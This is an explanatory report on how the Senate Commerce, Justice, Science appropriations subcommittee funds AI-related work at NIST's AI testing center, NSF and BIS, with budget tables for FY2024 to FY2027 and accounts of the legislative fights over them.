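# The Senate Commerce, Justice, Science Appropriations Subcommittee and federal funding for AI safety

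## How the subcommittee sets agency budgets

The Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS) writes the yearly Senate bill that funds the Departments of Commerce and Justice, NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and several smaller bodies. The Appropriations Committee has twelve subcommittees, each of which drafts one of the twelve bills that fund federal agencies. Three agencies in the CJS bill do work relevant to AI safety. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory agency in the Commerce Department, houses the federal center that tests AI models ("the AI center"), which was founded as the US AI Safety Institute. NSF funds university research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips.

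AI is a very small item in this bill. The law for fiscal year (FY) 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, provided $82.619 billion for CJS agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) divides that into $37.079 billion for Justice, $33.196 billion for the science agencies, $11.132 billion for Commerce and $1.212 billion for everything else. The AI center's $10 million is about one part in 8,000 of the total. The center competes for money with the FBI, the federal prisons, the Moon program and the census.

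Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, has chaired the subcommittee since January 2025 and led it from 2018 to early 2021. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired it in between, when Congress first set money aside for the AI center. The senior Democrat is now Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, where NIST has its main campus and NASA has its Goddard Space Flight Center. Van Hollen has opposed the Trump administration's proposed cuts to the science agencies. In 2023, Moran and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make federal agencies follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

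Senators of both parties are closer to each other on science funding than to the White House. Smith (2026) recalled in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that members of the subcommittee spoke up for NASA at a hearing in April 2026, when the administration wanted to cut the agency's budget by almost a quarter. The senators' stated reason for funding AI research is mostly economic. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI, alongside quantum information science and weather research, as a way "to enhance American competitiveness".

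### From the President's request to a law

The yearly cycle starts with the President's budget request, which agencies back up with detailed justifications. The request binds nobody. The subcommittee then holds hearings with agency heads and collects requests from other senators, both for national programs and for named local projects. (The Senate's term for these local projects is congressionally directed spending; most people call them earmarks.)

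Before the subcommittee writes its bill, a budget resolution, or a substitute for one, gives the full Appropriations Committee a single total for the year, and the committee divides it among its twelve subcommittees. Each share is called a 302(b) allocation, after a section of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. Any senator may object on the floor to a bill that exceeds its allocation, and overriding the objection takes 60 votes. Setting the allocations probably affects whether a new program gets money more than any later step does, because within a fixed allocation an increase for NIST has to come from another CJS agency.

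In FY2024 and FY2025, a statute also limited the total. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which suspended the federal debt limit, capped nondefense discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, excluding defense) at about $704 billion for FY2024 and $711 billion for FY2025, an increase of 1 percent, which is less than inflation. Exceeding a cap would have triggered automatic across-the-board cuts. The great majority of CJS money is nondefense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary by the committee's majority, lists $71.4 billion of the FY2026 total as nondefense and $6.6 billion as defense. So under the caps, the committee could not increase the CJS allocation much without shrinking another domestic bill, such as the one for health or for housing.

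Congress could exceed the caps with spending that it and the President designated as an emergency. The FY2024 CJS act contained $2.000 billion of such money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Requiring the President's designation gave the White House a say over the money that it would not otherwise have had. When Congress renewed these amounts for FY2025, it made them available only if the President designated "all such amounts" as emergency spending. The White House budget office designated $1.441 billion of the CJS money and left out $559 million. The statutory caps ended with FY2025, so the FY2026 and FY2027 allocations are political choices.

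Once the subcommittee has its allocation, the chair and the senior Democrat draft the bill. The full committee debates and amends it at a meeting called a markup, then votes on whether to report it to the Senate. Meanwhile, the House Appropriations Committee writes its own CJS bill. Formal conference committees have become rare, so leaders of the two appropriations committees usually negotiate a common text. Both chambers then vote on that text, often in a package with other bills, and the President signs it. Because a spending bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, the final text needs support from both parties even when one party controls Congress and the White House.

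### What binds an agency

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated amount. An authorization creates a program or recommends a level of funding for it, but normally provides no money. Other committees write the authorizations. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles most legislation on NIST, and the Banking Committee handles export controls. A law can therefore create an AI program and specify a dollar amount for it, but leave it without money until the CJS subcommittee funds it. The subcommittee also sometimes funds work that no authorization names, relying on an agency's general powers.

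An appropriations act typically gives each account one lump sum with a few conditions. More detailed instructions appear in a separate document, either the committee report for a bill in committee or a joint explanatory statement for a final law. Appropriators call these instructions report language, and most of Congress's directions to NIST on AI take this form.

Both kinds of text often set ceilings and floors on spending. "Up to" and "not to exceed" set a ceiling, so the agency may spend less than the amount, or nothing. "No less than" sets a floor, which the agency must reach and may exceed if the account has enough money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) used both in the first paragraph of its FY2027 draft, on the International Trade Administration. Out of $590 million, the agency would have to spend at least $16.4 million on enforcing certain trade duties against China and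 could spend no more than $294,300 on official entertaining abroad.

The legal force of either phrase depends on where it appears. A floor is law if it is in the act itself, but in an explanatory statement it is an instruction that courts generally will not enforce. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that when Congress appropriates a lump sum, wording in committee reports does not legally restrict how the agency divides it. A statement gains legal effect when the act incorporates it, for instance by requiring an agency to spend a sum on the projects listed in a particular table. Recent acts also contain a general clause that gives the explanatory statement the same effect as a conference committee's statement. The clause makes the statement the authoritative account of what Congress meant, but does not make every sentence of it law.

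Agencies mostly follow report language anyway, since the people who wrote it will write next year's budget. CJS acts also require an agency to notify both appropriations committees 15 days before it moves more than modest sums between programs. The weakest direction is an "up to" amount in an explanatory statement, which permits spending but doesn't require any. Congress used this form in FY2024 for the AI center's $10 million.

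### The FY2026 bill

For FY2026, the administration requested $67.719 billion for CJS agencies, 17.9 percent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service. The request would have cut the science agencies' funding by a third and increased funding for only a few agencies, including the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The Senate committee took up its bill on July 10, 2025, but a dispute over the site of the new FBI headquarters interrupted the meeting. In 2023 the government's property agency had chosen Greenbelt, Maryland. In early July 2025 the administration announced that the FBI would move instead to the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington. Van Hollen offered an amendment to keep the FBI from spending money on a move to anywhere but Greenbelt. One Republican, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, voted with the Democrats, and the amendment passed 15 to 14. Republicans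 who had supported the bill then turned against it, and Susan Collins of Maine, who chairs the full committee, recessed the meeting. On July 17 the committee removed the amendment and approved the bill 19 to 10. The dispute had delayed the bill's provisions on AI, research and export controls by a week, although it concerned none of them.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, a summary of the July text, lists the committee's bill at $79.711 billion. The Congressional Research Service lists it at $82.953 billion, counting only new appropriations. It does not subtract rescissions (cancellations of unspent money from earlier years) or make budget-scoring adjustments, such as the one for limits on withdrawals from the Crime Victims Fund, which holds criminal fines. The committees' totals account for items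 like these.

The House committee approved its version 34 to 28 in September. The Space Foundation, a nonprofit group that follows the space budget, put the House bill at about $76.8 billion, roughly $3 billion less than the Senate's. No CJS bill became law by October 1, and a 43-day government shutdown followed, the longest in US history.

In January 2026 the two committees released a negotiated text, packaged with the energy and interior bills. *House Passes Final FY2026 Funding Bill For NASA, Senate is Next* reported that some House Republicans objected to the CJS part, mainly over certain Democratic earmarks. The package still passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, and President Trump signed it on January 23 as Public Law 119-74.

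A committee summary with the same title as the July one gives the final total as $78.011 billion, $1.7 billion less than the Senate committee's bill. The Congressional Research Service puts the law at $82.619 billion, only $334 million less than its own total for the Senate bill. Both comparisons are sound, but comparing the Research Service's total for the law with the committee's total for the bill would make it look as if Congress had added almost $3 billion. By both counts, the final total was much closer to the Senate's bill than to the President's request.

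### Stopgaps and the unfinished FY2027 bill

When no regular bill has passed, Congress keeps agencies open with a continuing resolution (CR). The current CR began as a bill that the House narrowly passed on July 21, 2026. According to Smith, the Senate rewrote it and passed it 90 to 6 on August 8, and the House accepted the changes 370 to 48 on September 1. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) reports that the President signed it on September 2. The CR runs through December 11, covering 72 days, or about a fifth of the fiscal year.

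Under the CR, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), agencies may continue their FY2026 activities at the FY2026 rate and under the conditions of the FY2026 acts (section 101). They may not start or resume any project that had no funding in that year (section 104). Where a program normally pays out much of its money early in the year, the agency may not award grants that would pre-empt Congress's final decisions (section 109). Agencies must take "only the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going (section 110). They may spend faster to avoid furloughing staff, but only after cutting or postponing other administrative costs (section 112).

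The AI center can therefore keep testing models at last year's pace but cannot count on any increase proposed for FY2027. BIS is in a similar position, although both the House and Senate texts would give it far more than it has now.

Congress can write exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, into a CR. This one has three for the Commerce Department. The Census Bureau may spend faster to prepare for the 2030 census, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration must keep a weather satellite program on schedule, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration keeps some broadband money that would have expired. The Justice Department has exceptions for its lawyers, the Marshals Service and the FBI. The funding division has no exceptions for NIST, BIS or NSF.

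The CR also became part of a dispute over who controls spending. Until December 11, it blocks a proposed rule that would require senior political appointees to approve federal grants. According to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026), Patty Murray of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, regretted that the deal left out limits on "pocket rescissions". In a pocket rescission, the White House asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress can act. Agencies may therefore spend less than they did last year, even under a stopgap that continues last year's funding rate.

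Sometimes a stopgap becomes the budget for the whole year. In March 2025 Congress abandoned the regular FY2025 bills and extended FY2024 funding levels to the end of September. The Congressional Research Service found that most CJS accounts stayed flat, but several, including the NIST account that funds its laboratories and AI work, lost the money that had paid for earmarks in FY2024. A full-year continuing resolution also comes without a new explanatory statement, so the subcommittee loses its usual means of directing spending within each account.

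The administration requested $75.159 billion for FY2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill 32 to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* lists the bill's total as $77.341 billion, $670 million below FY2026.

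The Senate moved much later. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its CJS text and four other bills on November 12, and it had posted all twelve by November 16, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). The Senate's CJS bill totals $81.060 billion, about $3.7 billion more than the House bill.

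| Stage | Committees' total, net of offsets | New appropriations only |
|---|---|---|
| FY2026 request | – | $67.719 billion |
| FY2026 Senate committee bill | $79.711 billion | $82.953 billion |
| FY2026 House committee bill | about $76.8 billion | – |
| FY2026 law | $78.011 billion | $82.619 billion |
| FY2027 request | – | $75.159 billion |
| FY2027 House committee bill | $77.341 billion | – |
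| FY2027 Senate draft | $81.060 billion | – |

The Senate text is a draft. A notice above the blank bill and report numbers describes it as intended for the committee and its staff, "in preparation for markup". The statement on its first page that Moran reported the bill to the Senate in June 2026 is template wording. No record of a markup had appeared by early December. The draft and its explanatory statement are best read as the Senate's opening position in negotiations with the House, and neither directs any agency to do anything.

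Congress looks unlikely to finish a bill before the deadline. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican on the committee, told reporters in November that he had heard nobody discuss anything except another continuing resolution, lasting until "sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House has suggested an end date of March 31. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step toward combining a continuing resolution with the annual defense policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

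A delay into 2027 would change who sets the final amounts. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, and Democrats won control of the House in November. *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that every Democrat on the House committee opposed the House's $77.341 billion bill, so the bill would then lack a majority.

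## Funding for NIST's AI work and its AI testing center

NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards but does not regulate. Its laboratories, including those that work on AI, are funded through one account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS). The AI testing center has no account of its own. The executive branch decides how much of STRS the center receives, within limits that appropriators set in report language.

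### AI instructions before AI money

Congress asked NIST to work on AI several years before it set aside money for a testing center. In early 2019, an executive order directed NIST to plan the federal government's role in developing AI standards. The House committee's report on the FY2021 bill then directed the agency to develop what became its AI Risk Management Framework. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defense bill, also required the framework, which NIST published in January 2023.

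The 2020 act also authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work for FY2021, with the amount rising each year to about $94 million for FY2025. In FY2026, the first year after those authorizations ran out, appropriators set a minimum of $55 million.

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, months after the Senate committee had approved its FY2024 bill. The institute's first funding, "up to" $10 million, therefore came from the final negotiations between the House and Senate in March 2024. The institute was a new expense for NIST in a year when the agency's total budget fell by about a tenth.

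For FY2025 the administration requested about $48 million more for NIST's AI work, mainly for the institute. The Senate committee approved a CJS bill in July 2024, but it never became law, and a full-year continuing resolution replaced it in March 2025. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a briefing by two NIST officials, shows that laboratory funding stayed at the FY2024 level of $857.2 million, while the agency's total fell from $1.460 billion to $1.157 billion because it no longer included earmarks.

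Without a new explanatory statement, Congress also did not renew the $10 million ceiling or its other AI instructions to NIST. It did require agencies to submit spending plans, which would have shown how they divided their lump sums. But the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF "failed to provide substantive spending plans", according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025). The committee responded by reducing their freedom to transfer money between accounts. It based the following year's levels for NIST's AI, cybersecurity and quantum research on FY2024, presumably because FY2025 had no program levels to match.

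### FY2026: a floor for AI and a ceiling for the center

The Trump administration's first full budget request would have cut NIST to $832 million, including $707 million for the laboratories. The House subcommittee instead proposed $1.28 billion, about $123 million more than in FY2025, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.605 billion.

The Senate committee's report included $6 million for the center. It directed NIST to prioritize testing for AI capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern. It encouraged NIST to develop the ability to test the most capable models before their release, and to start doing so with companies in FY2026. It also called for NIST to assess advanced models from China and other adversaries, compare them with American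 ones, and publish regular unclassified findings. Other paragraphs covered AI-assisted fraud, a database of synthetic media, and tools to keep AI from helping people order dangerous DNA. The report set no separate amount for any of these tasks, and $6 million would pay for a few dozen specialists at most, before any computing costs.

According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the final explanatory statement provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the center. The center's figure is $4 million higher than the Senate's, but it is now a ceiling, whereas the Senate had specified a set amount. NIST could meet the $55 million minimum entirely with AI research elsewhere in its laboratories and give the center nothing. STRS money stays available until NIST spends it, so NIST can use whatever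 the center does not receive for other laboratory work, even in a later year.

The act itself specifies no amount for AI. The STRS paragraph in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) appropriates $1,249,239,000 and reserves $405,331,366 of it for earmarked outside projects listed in a table. NIST may not transfer that money to any other purpose. The AI testing center has no such protection, so its funding depends on NIST's choices and on goodwill between the agency and its appropriators.

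Descriptions of the deal often miss this distinction. In *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie describes the funding as "up to" $55 million, although that figure is a minimum. News reports commonly treat the center's $10 million as a fixed budget, although it is a maximum.

NIST's plan for dividing the money was still not final two months after the law passed. Agencies owed Congress their spending plans within 45 days, by March 9. In a March 27 presentation, Gates and Szakal listed NIST's plan as under executive branch review. They said NIST would protect four areas from cuts: measurements and standards for critical and emerging technologies, communications networks, cybersecurity and privacy, and measurement services. AI probably belongs to the first area, although their list does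 not name it.

### Staff losses in 2025

The center needs staff as well as money, and NIST lost employees in 2025 while its laboratory budget stayed flat. In February, news outlets reported that the agency was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees (mostly recent hires, who have weaker job protection), including some at the AI institute. It dismissed far fewer in March, but other employees accepted the government's resignation and early-retirement offers. Cuts aimed at recent hires are especially damaging to a new unit because they can affect nearly all of its staff.

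Appropriators responded mainly with notice requirements. In July 2025 the Senate committee directed every agency in its bill to give 90 days' written notice of a formal layoff. The final FY2026 agreement requires 45 days, according to Federal Budget IQ, and forbids agencies from cutting any program listed in the explanatory statement without the committees' approval. The Senate committee also asked NIST for a detailed spending plan for its highest-priority laboratory programs. These rules give Congress time to object to a layoff, but they do little about people who leave by choice and do not require NIST to refill jobs.

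### Where the $1.847 billion goes

NIST's total funding rose by $690 million, or 60 percent, in FY2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* credits the bill with "$1.25 billion to spur research advances" in fields including AI, but that figure is the whole STRS account, and almost a third of it is earmarks.

Gates and Szakal's breakdown separates NIST's own work from the rest. For FY2027, the table uses the House Appropriations Committee's report and the laboratory figure from the committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*.

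| Millions of dollars | NIST laboratories | Industrial services | Construction and repair | Earmarks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 law | 857.2 | 212.0 | 87.8 | 303.0 | 1,460.0 |
| FY2025 full-year CR | 857.2 | 212.0 | 87.8 | 0 | 1,156.9 |
| FY2026 request | 707.2 | 37.0 | 87.8 | 0 | 831.9 |
| FY2026 law | 843.9 | 212.0 | 128.0 | 663.2 | 1,847.1 |
| FY2027 House committee bill | 725 | 212.0 | 87.8 | 274.6 | about 1,299 |

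Earmarks account for $663.2 million of the $690 million increase. Funding for repairs to NIST's own buildings rose by $40.2 million, and funding for industrial services, which help manufacturers, stayed level. Although NIST's total was a record, funding for its laboratories, which include the AI center, fell by $13.3 million, or about 1.5 percent. The laboratories still received much more than the President had requested.

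About $405 million of the earmarks is in STRS and pays for research projects at universities and other institutions, some of them on AI. Another $258 million pays for construction of facilities that NIST does not own. Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement* lists among the recipients a cancer center at the University of Kansas, in Moran's state, and a health science complex at the University of Maine, in Collins's. The projects may well be worthwhile, but they have little to do with NIST's ability to test an AI model. The American Institute of Physics' *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) leaves earmarks out of its charts unless noted otherwise, which is the sensible way to follow the agency's budget.

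The repair money matters to NIST's laboratories. Recurring costs take about $57 million of the $128 million in repair funding each year. The rest pays for projects such as roof replacements, new chillers at the Boulder, Colorado, campus and the first stage of rebuilding the utility plant at NIST's main campus in Maryland.

For FY2027, the House bill would cut funding for the laboratories by $119 million, to $4 million below the administration's request. It would still set aside $274.6 million for earmarked research projects. The House report encourages NIST to support university computing testbeds for AI but does not specify an amount.

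The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NIST $1.1 billion with no breakdown, so the size of any cut is unclear. The figure is probably not comparable to NIST's FY2026 total of $1.847 billion with earmarks, which would imply a 40 percent cut. Without earmarks, the FY2026 total was $1.184 billion. If the $1.1 billion also excludes earmarks, the Senate is proposing a cut of roughly 7 percent, and if it covers only the STRS account, the laboratories might face no cut.

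### The center in late 2026

The Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center's leadership has been less stable than its funding. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. Other staff have left, and the center has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped.

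The halt conflicts at least partly with what appropriators asked for. The Senate's FY2026 report directed NIST to publish regular assessments of foreign models, and final explanatory statements customarily adopt committee instructions they do not contradict. Courts would not enforce such an instruction, so the committee's practical remedy is to write a stricter condition into the next bill.

Control of the center has also been moving toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both to help manage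 the center about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings about AI companies. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but either way the arrangement weakens the subcommittee's control over the center. The Senate Appropriations Committee says that relocating employees or reorganizing offices requires advance notice, but officials can easily set up an informal reporting line without calling it a reorganization.

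### How much money the center needs

In 2025, ARI organized a letter asking for more money for NIST, signed by two dozen advocacy groups, universities and AI companies. In April 2026, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) urged the leaders of the House committee and its CJS subcommittee to fund NIST's AI work fully, on the ground that testing and security research help keep the United States ahead. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Kratsios, a White House official, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration's budgets have nonetheless sought deep cuts to the laboratories around the center.

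The comparison with Britain is the most concrete argument. ABC News puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. The British institute also pays for outside research, and the American center can draw on the rest of NIST, so the gap in testing capacity is probably smaller than eight to one, but it is still large, particularly since most leading AI companies are American.

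The reasons for restraint are mostly practical. Raising the center's budget to $100 million without adding to STRS would take about 11 percent of the money for NIST's other laboratory programs, which range from cybersecurity to basic measurement. Adding to STRS within a fixed allocation would leave less for another CJS agency. Without a permanent director, the center may also struggle to hire quickly enough to use ten times its present budget well. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much money the center's work requires.

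The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to approve a bill that would give the center a permanent legal basis, according to the committee's Republicans. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" for the center's duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, acknowledging that the right figure was not yet known. Brian Babin of Texas, the committee's chair, also favored a higher number but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

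An authorization of $20 million would be twice the FY2026 ceiling, but the CJS subcommittee could still provide less, or nothing. NIST's experience with the 2020 act suggests that appropriators do not treat such figures as targets. The bill would help the center more by protecting it in law. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. After that, a secretary could shrink or neglect the center but could not abolish it without another act of Congress.

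Earlier attempts to provide that security have stalled. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the original institute into law, but the full Senate never voted on it. Another pending bill, S. 3952 in the Senate, has a subtitle on the center and on AI testbeds. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft, also has a section on the center. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which is far more contentious, and tying the two together could delay a measure that the Science Committee passed with no votes against it.

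## Funding for AI research at the National Science Foundation

NSF pays for research at universities and does little of its own. It awards the money mostly through competitive grants, with outside experts reviewing the proposals. In its FY2024 spending plan, the agency counted about $636 million as AI research, more than eleven times the minimum that appropriators set for NIST's AI work in FY2026. Congress leaves most decisions about that money to NSF.

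### How the money reaches AI research

Congress funds NSF through six accounts. One of them, Research and Related Activities ("the research account"), pays for most of NSF's AI research and received $7.177 billion in FY2026. The annual appropriations act leaves NSF to divide this account among its directorates for biology, engineering, computer science and other areas. The computer science directorate, which manages much of the AI work, had $989 million in FY2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026).

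The Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships, which Congress created in 2022 to turn research into usable technology, had another $618 million. For FY2026, the House committee encouraged NSF to use the directorate to expand partnerships with companies and told the agency to prioritize AI and quantum computing. The Senate Appropriations Committee supported the directorate but reminded NSF that the directorate's success depends on basic research in other fields.

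Report language often names a subject without giving a dollar amount. The Senate committee's FY2026 report, for example, provided "not less than" the FY2024 level for AI research, while it specified $185 million for one set of quantum science activities and $50 million for quantum research centers. *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science organizations, indicates that the final agreement kept the AI minimum.

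The minimum constrains NSF only loosely, because the agency decides which grants count as AI. NSF could report an increase for AI while funding much less computer science. The administration's FY2026 request, for example, would have raised the AI total by 3 percent, to $655 million, while cutting the computer science directorate by 65 percent, to $346 million.

### The AI Institutes, the computing pilot and the safety grants

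The National AI Research Institutes are university-led centers, each of which typically receives about $20 million over five years. NSF announced the first seven in 2020 and had funded more than two dozen by 2025. Most apply AI to a field such as farming, weather, education or materials, or work on the mathematics behind it. NSF pays the largest share, and other agencies, companies and foundations contribute. The Congressional Research Service lists Amazon, Capital One and Intel among the companies that have supported NSF's AI programs. The institute closest to AI safety is probably the University of Maryland-led Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, which NSF and NIST fund together.

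The Senate's FY2026 report does not name the institutes in its section on the research account. The institutes depend on the general minimum for AI funding and on the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which authorized such institutes but provided no money. NSF can therefore choose topics on scientific merit, but it could also let the institutes lapse without violating any specific instruction in the report.

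Appropriators set an amount for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program that gives researchers computing power, data, models and training. Academic groups often cannot afford the computing power for large AI experiments. NSF started a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits, many of which donated computing time or software. The pilot's first call for proposals focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, though the pilot now serves many fields.

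For FY2026, the House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot and the Senate committee proposed $30 million. The final agreement provided $30 million. The Senate also asked for a briefing within 90 days on the pilot's progress, what a full NAIRR would require, and its expected costs. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The pilot's appropriation is about 7 percent of that annual cost, although donated computing narrows the gap in actual capacity.

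The CREATE AI Act, which Jay Obernolte reintroduced in the House in 2025, would establish NAIRR in law. The CJS subcommittee would still decide the program's funding, as it would under the bill for NIST's testing center, and could keep the program at the size of a pilot.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the NSF program aimed most directly at AI safety. NSF opened it in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two philanthropic organizations that share donors. They planned to spend about $20 million over two years, with NSF and the philanthropies splitting the cost. The program funds research on systems that learn from data, including ways to keep them reliable in rare or extreme conditions, detect unsafe behavior, and support safety claims with evidence. NSF announced the first $10.9 million in awards later in 2023. The original call for proposals set deadlines only in 2023 and 2024.

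The Senate's FY2026 report does not mention this program in the research section either. The closest item is a paragraph encouraging NSF to fund research on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI", so that people can better understand how models reach their outputs. The committee suggested funding this through a pilot program, authorized by the 2020 act, for urgent topics, but it did not specify an amount or require NSF to report on what it did. Another paragraph encouraged social scientists and ethicists to develop practical guidelines for organizations that deploy AI, also without specifying an amount.

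The safety program amounted to roughly $10 million a year, half of it from donors, equivalent to less than 2 percent of NSF's AI spending. That figure understates the agency's safety work, since ordinary grants in computer science, cybersecurity and statistics can cover the same questions. NSF does not publish a total for its spending on AI safety.

Government-wide figures also do not show how much is spent on AI safety research. Each year the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which coordinates federal computing research, publishes a supplement to the President's budget in which agencies report their spending by category. The AI total combines projects that are mainly about AI with the AI portions of projects in other categories, such as robotics or cybersecurity. The nondefense request for FY2025 was about $3.3 billion. The categories have no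 separate line for safety, so a grant to make a model faster and a grant to detect deception in one can both count as AI research. An increase in the NITRD total is therefore not evidence that safety research has increased.

### What Congress authorized and what it provided

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 planned to more than double NSF's budget within five years, but appropriators never came close to providing that much money.

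| Billions of dollars | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 11.897 | 9.877 | 2.020 |
| FY2024 | 15.647 | 9.060 | 6.587 |
| FY2025 | 16.707 | 9.060 | 7.647 |
| FY2026 | 17.832 | 8.750 | 9.082 |
| FY2027 | 18.919 | not yet settled | – |

The amounts for FY2023 through FY2025 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the FY2023 amount includes $1.038 billion in supplemental funding. For FY2026, NSF received 49 percent of its authorized level. For FY2024, NSF planned to give its technology directorate an even smaller share, 18 percent of the $3.35 billion the act authorized for it.

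NIST has also received less than the act authorized, though the gap is smaller. The act authorized about $979 million for NIST's laboratories in FY2023 and more in later years. Congress appropriated $953 million in FY2023, including earmarks, for the account that funds them. By FY2026 the laboratories had about $844 million, excluding earmarks, which was 14 percent less than the FY2023 authorization.

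NSF never had the money it is short, so the whole shortfall should not be counted as a cut, but the authorized programs did give the agency new duties. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, criticizes authorization bills that "loaded the agency with obligations and never sent the money", though he adds that the appropriations committees never stopped defending NSF. Inflation has also reduced the budget's purchasing power. In constant dollars, NSF's FY2025 appropriation was only $195 million higher than its FY2003 appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

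Some critics question whether more federal research spending has produced more discovery, and would rather limit it to fields closely tied to national competitiveness. Private money is more plentiful in AI than in any other field, which strengthens their case for leaving more AI research to companies. That case is weaker for much safety research, because no company expects to profit from it or because it might reflect badly on a company's product.

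### The fights over FY2026 and FY2027

The administration has twice proposed cutting NSF by more than half. The table combines research and education funding because the administration and the House want to merge the two accounts. The FY2027 amounts for the request and the House bill are from COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

| Millions of dollars | Request | House committee bill | Senate text | Law |
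|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026, NSF total | 3,903 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 8,750 |
| FY2026, research and education | 3,276 | 6,373 | 8,177 | 8,115 |
| FY2027, NSF total | 3,963 | 7,000 | about 8,830 | – |
| FY2027, research and education | 3,410 | 6,440 | – | – |

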